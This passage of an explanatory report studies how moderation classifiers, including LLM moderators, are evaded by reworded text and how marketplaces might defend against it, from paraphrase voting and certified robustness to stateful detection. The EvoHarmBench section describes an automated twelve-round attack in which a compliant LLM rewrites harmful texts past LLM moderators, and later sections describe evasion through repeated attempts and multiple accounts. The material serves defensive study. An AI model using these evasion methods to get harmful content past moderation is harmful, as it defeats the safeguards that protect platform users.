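The researchers split the training posts into two sets and add adversarial examples to both. They train the detectors on one set with the weighting network fixed, then train the network on the other set with the detectors fixed, and repeat. If both used the same posts, the network would learn to give more weight to detectors that had merely memorised those posts.

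### Results on rumours, hate speech and extremism

Chai and colleagues tested the method on rumours on Twitter, hate speech, and posts from a white supremacist forum. They defined the attack success rate as the share of adversarial examples that the detector misjudged. They calculated this share separately for harmful and harmless posts, then averaged the two. The table shows the rate for BERT alone, then for BERT with paraphrase voting.

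| Posts | Altered characters | Synonyms | Rephrased sentences | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 56.9%, 16.0% | 58.3%, 16.4% | 43.6%, 23.3% | 75.0%, 31.9% |
| Hate speech | 65.3%, 23.5% | 53.6%, 29.3% | 51.4%, 32.7% | 68.2%, 34.1% |
| Extremist posts | 65.1%, 23.2% | 45.1%, 28.3% | 45.7%, 42.0% | 70.7%, 41.3% |

Voting helps most with altered characters, probably because a language model that rephrases a misspelled post also tends to correct it. A marketplace could get much of that benefit with less computation by using normalisation and a spelling corrector. Voting helps least with rephrased sentences, where the gain on extremist posts is under four points. Of the changes tested, rephrasing is the closest to what a shopper does by typing "hot water jug".

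The next table compares defences by their worst result across the four attacks. "Cleaned once" means a language model rewrites the post once and the detector scores only the new version. ARText, from 2022, combines several detectors with adversarial training.

| Defence | Rumours | Hate speech | Extremist posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 75.0% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| BERT, post cleaned once | 34.5% | 40.0% | 44.8% |
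| BERT, paraphrase voting | 31.9% | 34.1% | 42.0% |
| Five detectors, ARText | 27.0% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Five detectors, paraphrase voting | 19.7% | 26.2% | 31.0% |

With one detector, cleaning the post once came within three points of the voting method on rumours and extremist posts, and it leaves only one version to classify. On rephrased rumours it did better than voting, with a rate of 19.8% against 23.3%. The hate-speech figures are the least certain because that test set had only 100 posts.

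These results leave out the learned weights and the alternating training. For the complete system, Chai and colleagues gave the competing methods the same five detectors and trained on three of the attacks, keeping the mixed one back as a new attack. On rumours, accuracy after the known attacks was 2.3% higher than the strongest competitor's. Under the new attack, the success rate was 13.2%, compared with 15.1% for ARText. (The paper's text names another method, at 15.4%, as the best competitor, but its table gives ARText the lower rate.)

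The systems had not been trained on this attack, but it combines changes to characters and words much like those used in training. The test therefore simulates a shopper who mixes familiar tricks more closely than one who uses a new code. Every method also seems to have been tested on the same prepared examples, so nobody searched for posts that would fool the complete system specifically.

Chai and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system. The table gives accuracy on rumours after each kind of attack.

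| Version | Known attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Fixed weights | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial training of the detectors only | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| No adversarial training | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Best single detector | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Using several detectors provides most of the benefit, adding almost 14 points under the new attack. The learned weights add about one point, and training the weighting network alongside the detectors adds 0.4 to 1.4 points. A marketplace could reasonably start with a few different detectors, ordinary adversarial training and fixed weights.

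### Proving that no listed rewording works

Tests like these cover only the rewordings that someone tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no rewording within a defined set can change the classifier's decision on a given text.

One way to get such a proof is to calculate interval bounds, the lowest and highest values that each part of the model can produce. In the simplified classifier that adds up a number for each token, the total for "electric kettle" starts at −1 and gains 0.5 for "electric" and 4 for "kettle". Suppose the allowed replacements are "cordless" (0.3) or "plug-in" (0.1) for "electric", and "boiler" (2.8) for "kettle". The lowest possible total is −1 + 0.1 + 2.8 = 1.9, which gives a score of 0.87. That is above the threshold of 0.80, so the marketplace has proved, without classifying each of the six combinations, that it will block them all.

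If the list also allows "jug" (−0.5) in place of "kettle", the lowest score falls to 0.20 and the proof fails. In a transformer, the intervals also widen from layer to layer, so the calculation can fail to certify a query even when no allowed rewording would get past the classifier.

A second approach uses votes over random edits, which works with any classifier. *SAFER*, a method that Ye, Gong and Liu published in 2020, randomly replaces words with their synonyms, classifies many of the resulting versions and combines the results. The guarantee comes from the overlap between synonym lists. Suppose the list for "kettle" is "kettle, boiler, urn" and the list for "urn" is "kettle, urn, vase". The two lists share two of their three words, so at least two-thirds of the random versions of "electric kettle" and "electric urn" match. If the classifier flags 90% of the versions of "electric kettle",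 it must flag at least

90% − 33% = 57%

of the versions of "electric urn". That is still a majority, so changing "kettle" to "urn" can't reverse the decision.

In practice, the system estimates the 90% from a sample. If it flags 900 of 1,000 random versions, the true share is at least about 88%, with 95% confidence. Classifying 1,000 versions of each query takes a lot of computation, but a short query may not need that many. If each of three words has five allowed choices, there are only 125 versions, and a marketplace could classify them all in advance for its most common searches.

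Some methods hide words at random instead of replacing them, then classify many versions of the text and take a vote. Their guarantee covers any change to a limited number of words. If each version of a 20-word post keeps six words, changing one word affects 30% of the versions, so a 90% vote can't fall below 60%. These methods work much less well on a three-word query. If each version keeps two words, changing one word affects two-thirds of the versions, and even a unanimous vote could be overturned. If each version keeps one word, the change affects only a third of the versions, but only a third of the versions of "cordless electric kettle" contain the word "kettle".

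This is partly desirable, because changing one word can turn "cordless electric kettle" into "cordless electric drill", and a classifier that had to give both the same label would be useless.

### Where a guarantee stops

A certificate covers only the changes in its list. Chai and colleagues tested *SAFER* as an ordinary defence, without calculating certificates. The highest attack success rate against it was 61.4% on rumours, compared with 75.0% for BERT alone, and 67.9% on hate speech, compared with 68.2%. Those highest rates came from the mixed attack, which makes changes that a list of synonyms doesn't include.

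The results were uneven even against synonyms, with the attack success rate falling from 58.3% to 47.2% on rumours but rising from 53.6% to 61.0% on hate speech. An attacker can also use synonyms that aren't on the defender's list, and a certificate protects only texts on which the vote is clear enough.

Chai and colleagues see further weaknesses in voting over random edits. The method treats every word as equally likely to change, while people trying to evade a filter change the words that matter most. It often gives every version an equal vote, although the classifier is more reliable on some than on others. It is also hard to apply to whole sentences, because nobody can list every way to rephrase one.

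Newer methods change how the random versions are made. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with others of similar meaning, then chooses the label the classifier gives most often. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the text at a variable rate, which could matter for search because a rate that suits a long post may leave almost nothing of a short query. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) addresses word replacement with a "growth bound matrix" instead of random votes, limiting how strongly changes in the input affect the output.

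These checks do not help with a new code. If sellers start using "blue scarf" to mean a kettle, a list of synonyms for "kettle" written before then will not contain the phrase. A proof that covers "boiler" and "urn" will still hold, but shoppers will be able to find kettles by typing "blue scarf". Adding the phrase to the list later would be worse than useless if the proof then succeeded, because it would guarantee that the marketplace treats everyone looking for a blue scarf as if they wanted a kettle.

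### Fitting the checks into a search

Chai and colleagues consider their system efficient enough for practical use. But a search engine has only milliseconds to answer, while a social media site can hold a post back for a few seconds.

Writing the paraphrases is probably the slowest part, because a language model produces text one token at a time. If five paraphrases take 25 tokens in total and each token takes 10 milliseconds, writing them adds a quarter of a second. The 30 classifications can run in parallel, so they add more to the computing cost than to the delay.

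A large model can do some of the work outside the live search. At JD.com, a 15-billion-parameter model corrects queries and sends updates to an online dictionary in near real time. Zhai and colleagues report that this raised the correction service's F1 score by 10%. The kettle marketplace could keep a similar dictionary of decisions. A large model would judge "hot water jug" once, perhaps a few seconds after it first appeared, and the site could look up that decision for later searches. The first shopper's search might get through before the model had judged it.

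### Sending uncertain queries to a larger model

A marketplace can also use the large model during a search, only for queries that are hard for the small one to classify. For example, it could block queries that score above 0.80, pass those below 0.10, and send the rest to the large model.

Suppose the site receives ten million queries a day and 2% of them score between 0.10 and 0.80. The larger model then handles 200,000 queries a day, or about 2.3 a second. If traffic at the busiest time is three times the average and each answer takes half a second, it has three or four queries in progress at once. In general, if a share *u* of queries goes to the larger model,

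average cost per query = cost of the small model + *u* × cost of the large model.

If the large model costs 100 times as much per query as the small one, using both costs three times as much as using the small model alone. The added delay averages only 10 milliseconds per query, but one shopper in 50 waits an extra half-second.

Whether this improves screening depends on how well the larger model classifies borderline queries. In the earlier example, 10,000 of the ten million queries were for kettles, and the small classifier caught 9,000 of them at its high threshold. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 it missed fall in the uncertain range, and the larger model recognises 80% of those. The table compares this with lowering the small classifier's threshold.

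| Approach | Kettle queries caught | Ordinary queries blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, high threshold | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |
| Small model, medium threshold | 9,330 | 9,990 | 48% |
| Both models, larger one wrongly flags 0.5% | 9,480 | 1,996 | 83% |
| Both models, larger one wrongly flags 10% | 9,480 | 20,939 | 31% |

If the larger model has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, using both models is clearly better than lowering the threshold. At 10%, adding the larger model does more harm than good, and GPT-5.4 had about that rate on ordinary posts when it was given a guide to coded language. A marketplace should therefore measure the larger model's false alarm rate on borderline queries before letting it block anything. The rate on all traffic would look much better, because most ordinary queries are easy.

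The other 400 missed queries never reach the larger model, because the small model classifies them as ordinary with high confidence. One of them is "blue scarf", which scored 0.02. Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Chai and colleagues cite a well-known example in which tiny changes to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

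Disagreement between detectors can also help choose which queries need a closer check. Suppose two small models score "hot water jug" at 0.05 and 0.60. Their average of 0.33 falls in the uncertain range, although the first model alone would have let the query through. Both models would score "blue scarf" near zero, so that query would pass.

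## Users who keep rewording after a block

When a marketplace blocks a search, the shopper can change a few words and try again. The block shows which wording failed, so each attempt can build on the last. A test that tries each harmful text only once misses this and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. A marketplace can respond by also considering the shopper's recent searches or account history, though this reduces privacy somewhat and disadvantages some people who merely rephrase. The evidence comes from posts, listings, comments, chatbot requests, images and one trial of search warnings, and none of it measures repeated rewording against a marketplace's query classifier.

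### What a block gives away

Suppose a shopper searches the kettle marketplace for "cordless electric kettle" and it shows a warning. The shopper then searches for "cordless electric" and gets a page of drills and toothbrushes, so "kettle" must have caused the block.

The results page also helps the shopper, because it shows whether a wording that passed the classifier brings up kettles. The shopper doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, and each attempt takes a few seconds.

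### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each rewording independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* = 12 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Seven attempts are enough to make success more likely than failure. A test that allows only one attempt would measure an attack success rate of 10%. For a shopper, *p* must be the chance that a rewording passes the classifier, keeps its meaning and finds the product.

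Real attempts are not independent, because shoppers learn from each block and their chances improve. If the chance of success per attempt, *p*, starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.02 with every attempt, the chance of succeeding within twelve attempts is 94%. But queries for some products are much harder to reword than others. If half of the shoppers have a 20% chance on each attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 10%, but only 47% of all shoppers succeed within twelve attempts.

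The formula also assumes that people keep trying, and most may not. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied the warnings that Pornhub showed to people in the UK who searched for sexual images of children. Of about 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning, almost 82% had only one, and about 0.15% had more than seven.

These figures probably overstate how many people stopped. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024), the site blocks searches using a list of banned terms. A rewording missing from the list would have triggered no warning, so someone who evaded the filter would appear in the data to have given up. The sessions also relied on a browser cookie, so someone who continued in a private window or on another device would have counted as a new session.

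### Twelve rounds against leading models

In *EvoHarmBench* (August 2026), Alibaba researchers measured the added effect of repeated rewriting. They started with 5,002 real Chinese texts that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The texts cover the same five kinds of harmful content as the Yuvion tests, and the researchers sorted them into 229 groups by meaning and disguise.

Each moderation model first judged the original human-written texts. A language model then rewrote all the texts in a group using one shared approach, which the test program revised over twelve rounds based on the moderation model's decisions. The program kept a revision only if it improved the group's results. A rewrite counts as a success if it passes moderation and another model scores it at least 0.5 out of 1 for how much of the harmful meaning survives, so a rewrite that passes by becoming harmless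 doesn't count. The attack success rate is the share of all texts with a successful rewrite.

| Moderation model | Original texts missed | Attack success rate after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
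| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Some groups that looked safe in a one-time test were among the weakest after repeated attempts. The seven models caught every original text in one group of gambling promotions, but after twelve rounds the average attack success rate for that group was 85.7%. Success generally rose fast in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a user who makes only a few attempts could get much of the benefit of rewording.

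If twelve independent attempts each had a 38.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.7% of the time. The measured figure is lower partly because the program had to find an approach that worked for a whole group. A person who wants to get one text through can keep whichever version passes.

The rewrites also worked on models that weren't used to develop them. The researchers tested 1,000 final rewrites aimed at each of three models on the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, which is 66% to 73% of the success rate against the original target.

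Training on a fixed collection of texts helped little. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 texts from a real moderation service, half of them harmful. The texts weren't chosen to fool the models, so this wasn't adversarial training. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% against Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These results suggest that labelled examples of past violations are a weak defence against someone who adapts.

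### What the 80% depends on

The results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. The main test used only DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which refused, gave warnings or wrote compliant text in response to 79% of the requests. Gemini had already missed 37.1% of the original texts, so twelve rounds with Qwen3-32B added less than three percentage points. The 80.3% therefore shows what a capable and willing rewriter can achieve, and not every persistent user will do as well.

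The automatic score for whether a rewrite keeps its meaning is also imperfect. The researchers asked people to judge 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, and the score matched their judgments on only 61%. People found harm in 84% of the rewrites that the score counted as harmful, but also in 77% of those it rejected. The researchers conclude that their attack success rate is a lower bound.

That conclusion is doubtful when the rate is already 80.3%. If people would reject 16% of the counted successes, about 67% of the texts would still count as successes. The score could have missed successes only among the other 19.7% of texts, and if 77% of those were successes, they would add about 15 points. If the sample is typical, the corrected rate is between 67% and 82.5%.

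The test has other limits as evidence about search. It contains no harmless texts, so a model that blocked nearly everything would have done very well. The original texts had already got past a platform's moderation, so 38.4% is higher than the miss rate for harmful posts in general. The rewriting process had access to the moderation model's reasons, which a shopper wouldn't get. The rewrites also only had to make sense to a reader, while a reworded query has to find a product too. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better. The test is still strong evidence that a model can do well on fixed examples and have a serious weakness.

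### Linking a shopper's searches

A marketplace can make it harder to get past a block by rewording if it stores each shopper's recent searches. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this kind of defence for image classifiers, which attackers often probe with many nearly identical images. As *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes it, the system stores past queries and compares each new one with them. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it rejects the query or bans the account.

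For marketplace searches, a recent block is probably a better clue that someone is rewording a banned query than a series of near-copies. Fooling an image classifier can take tens of thousands of similar queries, but a shopper may need only three, and a reworded search like "hot water jug" shares no words with "electric kettle". Suppose kettles are banned and 10,000 people search for "hot water jug", 100 of whom want a kettle. In the previous ten minutes, 50 of those 100 and 10 of the other 9,900 had a kettle search blocked. If the marketplace blocks the phrase only for people with a recent block, it stops 50 kettle shoppers and 10 other people, a precision of 83%. Blocking the phrase for everyone would have a precision of 1%.

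The rule misses the 50 people who typed "hot water jug" first. It would do even worse with a coded term, because someone who already knows that "blue scarf" means a kettle has no reason to type "kettle".

Rewording a query that wasn't blocked is poor evidence of evasion, because honest shoppers do it all the time. *Context-Aware Query Rewriting for Improving Users' Search Experience on E-commerce Websites* (2022) draws on about three million shopping sessions, each with at least five searches before a purchase. *Intent term selection and refinement in e-commerce queries* (2019) found that shoppers in a large retailer's logs corrected their spelling and asked for the same product in other words. *Query Reformulation in E-Commerce Search* (Hirsch, Guy and colleagues, 2020) predicted with good accuracy, before an eBay shopper had seen any results, whether the shopper would rephrase the query.

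A shopper who rewords a query soon after a block may not be trying to evade the filter. Suppose 10 of every 100 blocks are mistakes, such as a block on "kettle descaler". All 10 of those shoppers reword their queries, because they want something the site sells, and so do 30 of the 90 who were correctly blocked. A quarter of the rewordings are then innocent. A site that treats every rewording after a block as evasion would penalize shoppers it had already blocked by mistake.

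Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, address a similar problem with images. A detector that relies on similarity can mistake successive frames from a security camera for an attack because they look alike. In a real attack, however, each query depends on the answer to earlier ones, which leaves a pattern over time in the model's scores. Also checking for that pattern kept the false alarm rate to at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing method, while still catching the attacks.

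A marketplace could likewise check whether a shopper's scores fall with each attempt, for example from 0.97 to 0.60 to 0.20. But three scores are far weaker evidence than thousands of scores, and an honest shopper who stops searching for kettles and searches for a jug instead would produce the same sequence.

### Account history

Rewording a query doesn't change the account's age or history. *Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models* (Katyal, 2026) tests how much such information helps in another field, detecting automated accounts on Twitter. One classifier used the text of an account's profile and a sample post, and the other used 24 facts about the account, such as its age and number of followers.

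Katyal measured a text classifier and a behavioural classifier by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the bots' posts to resemble human ones in their links, hashtags, mentions and capitals lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785, while the behavioural classifier's stayed at 0.981.

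Rewording the posts could hardly have affected the detector, because none of the 24 facts it uses depends on what a post says. The more useful finding is that these facts separated bots from people so well before any rewording. That may be partly due to the sample of 2,432 accounts, in which 46% of the human accounts were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. The data also date from 2017 and 2018, and the posts were reworded using simple rules instead of a language model. Bot operators can also buy old accounts.

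The analogy with shopping is loose. Bots differ from people in many ways, but someone who wants a kettle may have a ten-year-old account full of ordinary purchases. Account history is likely to be more informative about sellers, who have to list banned goods repeatedly.

The second-hand marketplace Xianyu has used the connections between accounts to find spam in the comments under its listings. Li, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built one network that links users to the items they have commented on and another that links similar comments by different users under different items. The classifier labels a comment partly based on its neighbours in both networks. This helps detect comments that only invite people to look at the writer's profile photo, which contain no suspicious words but stand out if the same person has posted similar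 invitations elsewhere.

With the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, Xianyu's previous classifier caught 54.9% of spam. Adding the direct connections of users and items raised this to 66.9%, and the complete system reached 71.0%. The previous classifier already used some facts about users and items, so the gain came from the connections.

The same precision would be much harder to reach for searches. Spam made up about 4% of the labelled comments, so 90% precision allowed a false alarm rate of roughly 0.34%. On the kettle marketplace, where one query in a thousand is for a kettle, the same false alarm rate and 71% recall would give a precision of about 17%. A network of searches might be more useful for finding new wordings. If moderators remove a disguised kettle and find that 40 of its last 50 visitors had searched for "purple moon scarf", they can block that phrase.

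As the attack in *PETGEN* (2021) demonstrated, text written to fit a user's earlier posts can also fool classifiers that judge whole histories.

### Attempts spread over many accounts

A user can also divide the attempts among several accounts, so that each has only one or two blocks. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines this problem for chatbots, where a competitor may try to copy a model by sending it questions from many accounts. Monitors that scored each account separately caught almost none of the simulated campaigns. One that checked for groups of accounts moving in the same direction caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. But when the colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no method that was both sensitive and reliable.

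The main obstacle is that ordinary users also act alike. Suppose a site accepts a false alarm in a share α of weeks, and in a share π of weeks some innocent group behaves exactly as the campaign would. Khilar shows that no detector can then catch the campaign more often than

α / π

of the time. If α is 1% and π is 10%, the limit is 10%. On a marketplace, the curious readers who search for "blue scarf" after a newspaper exposes the code could be such a group.

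### Limits on attempts and quieter refusals

A limit on attempts reduces *n* in the formula. With *p* = 0.1, a shopper who gets three attempts has a 27% chance of success, compared with 72% for twelve. The limit should count blocks instead of searches, because five searches are normal for an honest shopper. A shopper can easily get around the limit by using four devices with three attempts each, which brings the total back to twelve.

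A gentler response is to apply a lower threshold for a few minutes after a block. In the earlier example with ten million queries, the high threshold produced about 10,000 blocks, and lowering it for everyone wrongly flagged 99,900 searches. Suppose the 10,000 blocks lead to 20,000 further searches. Even if the low threshold wrongly flags 10% of these, because many of the shoppers want things related to kettles, that makes 2,000 wrong flags compared with 99,900, all among the searches where evasion is most likely.

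A marketplace can also reveal less about why it blocked a query, and it should certainly not show the classifier's score or the word that caused the block. Lee and colleagues note that rounding the scores or adding noise to them easily stops attacks that depend on scores. Attacks that use only the final decision still work, though they need many more queries.

The site could go further and leave banned products out of the results without any message. A shopper who sees no kettles then can't tell whether the filter removed them or the site has none. But if kettles appear, the shopper knows that the wording worked. Omitting the message therefore makes it harder to learn from failed searches, but it doesn't make any given rewording less likely to succeed.

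If a site blocks a search without saying so, a shopper whose search was wrongly blocked doesn't find out and can't complain, and a person who needs help isn't offered any. In the UK trial, a chatbot that appeared with the warning received 1,656 requests for information about a support service. The share of searches that triggered a warning also fell during the trial, although there were no figures from before the warnings began, and some users may have switched to wordings that weren't on the list. For searches about self-harm, a visible offer of help is worth making even though it reveals that the search was blocked. For kettle searches, a short general notice with a way to report a mistake seems a reasonable compromise.

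### Retraining as wordings change

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of reworded queries just after retraining and loses four percentage points a week as shoppers adapt. Its average recall is 56% if it is retrained every twelve weeks, 72% if every four weeks, and 78% if every week. Most of the gain comes from moving to four-week retraining, so a site should measure how fast its own recall falls before retraining more often than that. It can do this by keeping an old version of the classifier and testing it on each week's newly discovered wordings.

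Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that Xianyu's spam system rebuilt its networks every day from the previous month's logs. Users could appeal a penalty, and appeals that human reviewers upheld became new training examples. Appeals help correct false alarms but, like the user reports at NAVER, are unlikely to reveal successful evasions.

Recent data can also be misleading. In Khilar's tests, the monitors came to treat campaigns that grew slowly enough as normal traffic, and detection dropped sharply. A marketplace that sets its thresholds from last month's searches could make the same mistake if a new code spreads gradually. Keeping a set of older, checked queries for comparison would help.

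Each new version of the classifier also needs a test with repeated attempts. The marketplace could give the same people or the same rewriting model twelve tries per product each time, and record the success rate after one, three and twelve tries. Keeping the rewriter the same matters because, in *EvoHarmBench*, changing it made a larger difference than changing the moderation model.

### Privacy and mistaken suspicion

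These defences need very different amounts of personal data. To apply a lower threshold after a block, a site has to store only the category of the block and an expiry time, not a name or the text of the search. Using account history requires keeping records for months or years, and a leaked record of searches about self-harm could do serious damage.

Tracking people across devices would close some gaps in session data, but Scanlan and colleagues warn that tracking a user through the whole of such a system would raise far greater privacy concerns. It would also record everyone's searches to find a few persistent people.

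Katyal cites evidence that bot detectors can wrongly flag non-English speakers more often than others, and recommends that a person review the results before a site acts on them. Session checks could have the same problem, because people shopping in a second language probably misspell and reword their searches more often, and these checks treat both as suspicious.

Being under suspicion is unpleasant in itself. In the UK trial, some people who contacted the helpline after a single warning were panicked and feared that the police would come. A warning about illegal goods might have the same effect, though a warning about an everyday item such as a kettle would be unlikely to.

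A marketplace's response to rewording should depend on how good the evidence is. A reworded query after a block can justify a stricter check for ten minutes, since an honest shopper loses little if the suspicion is wrong, but it can't justify closing an account. Stronger action may be justified against a seller who has listed the same disguised item forty times, because a moderator can look at the listings and decide.
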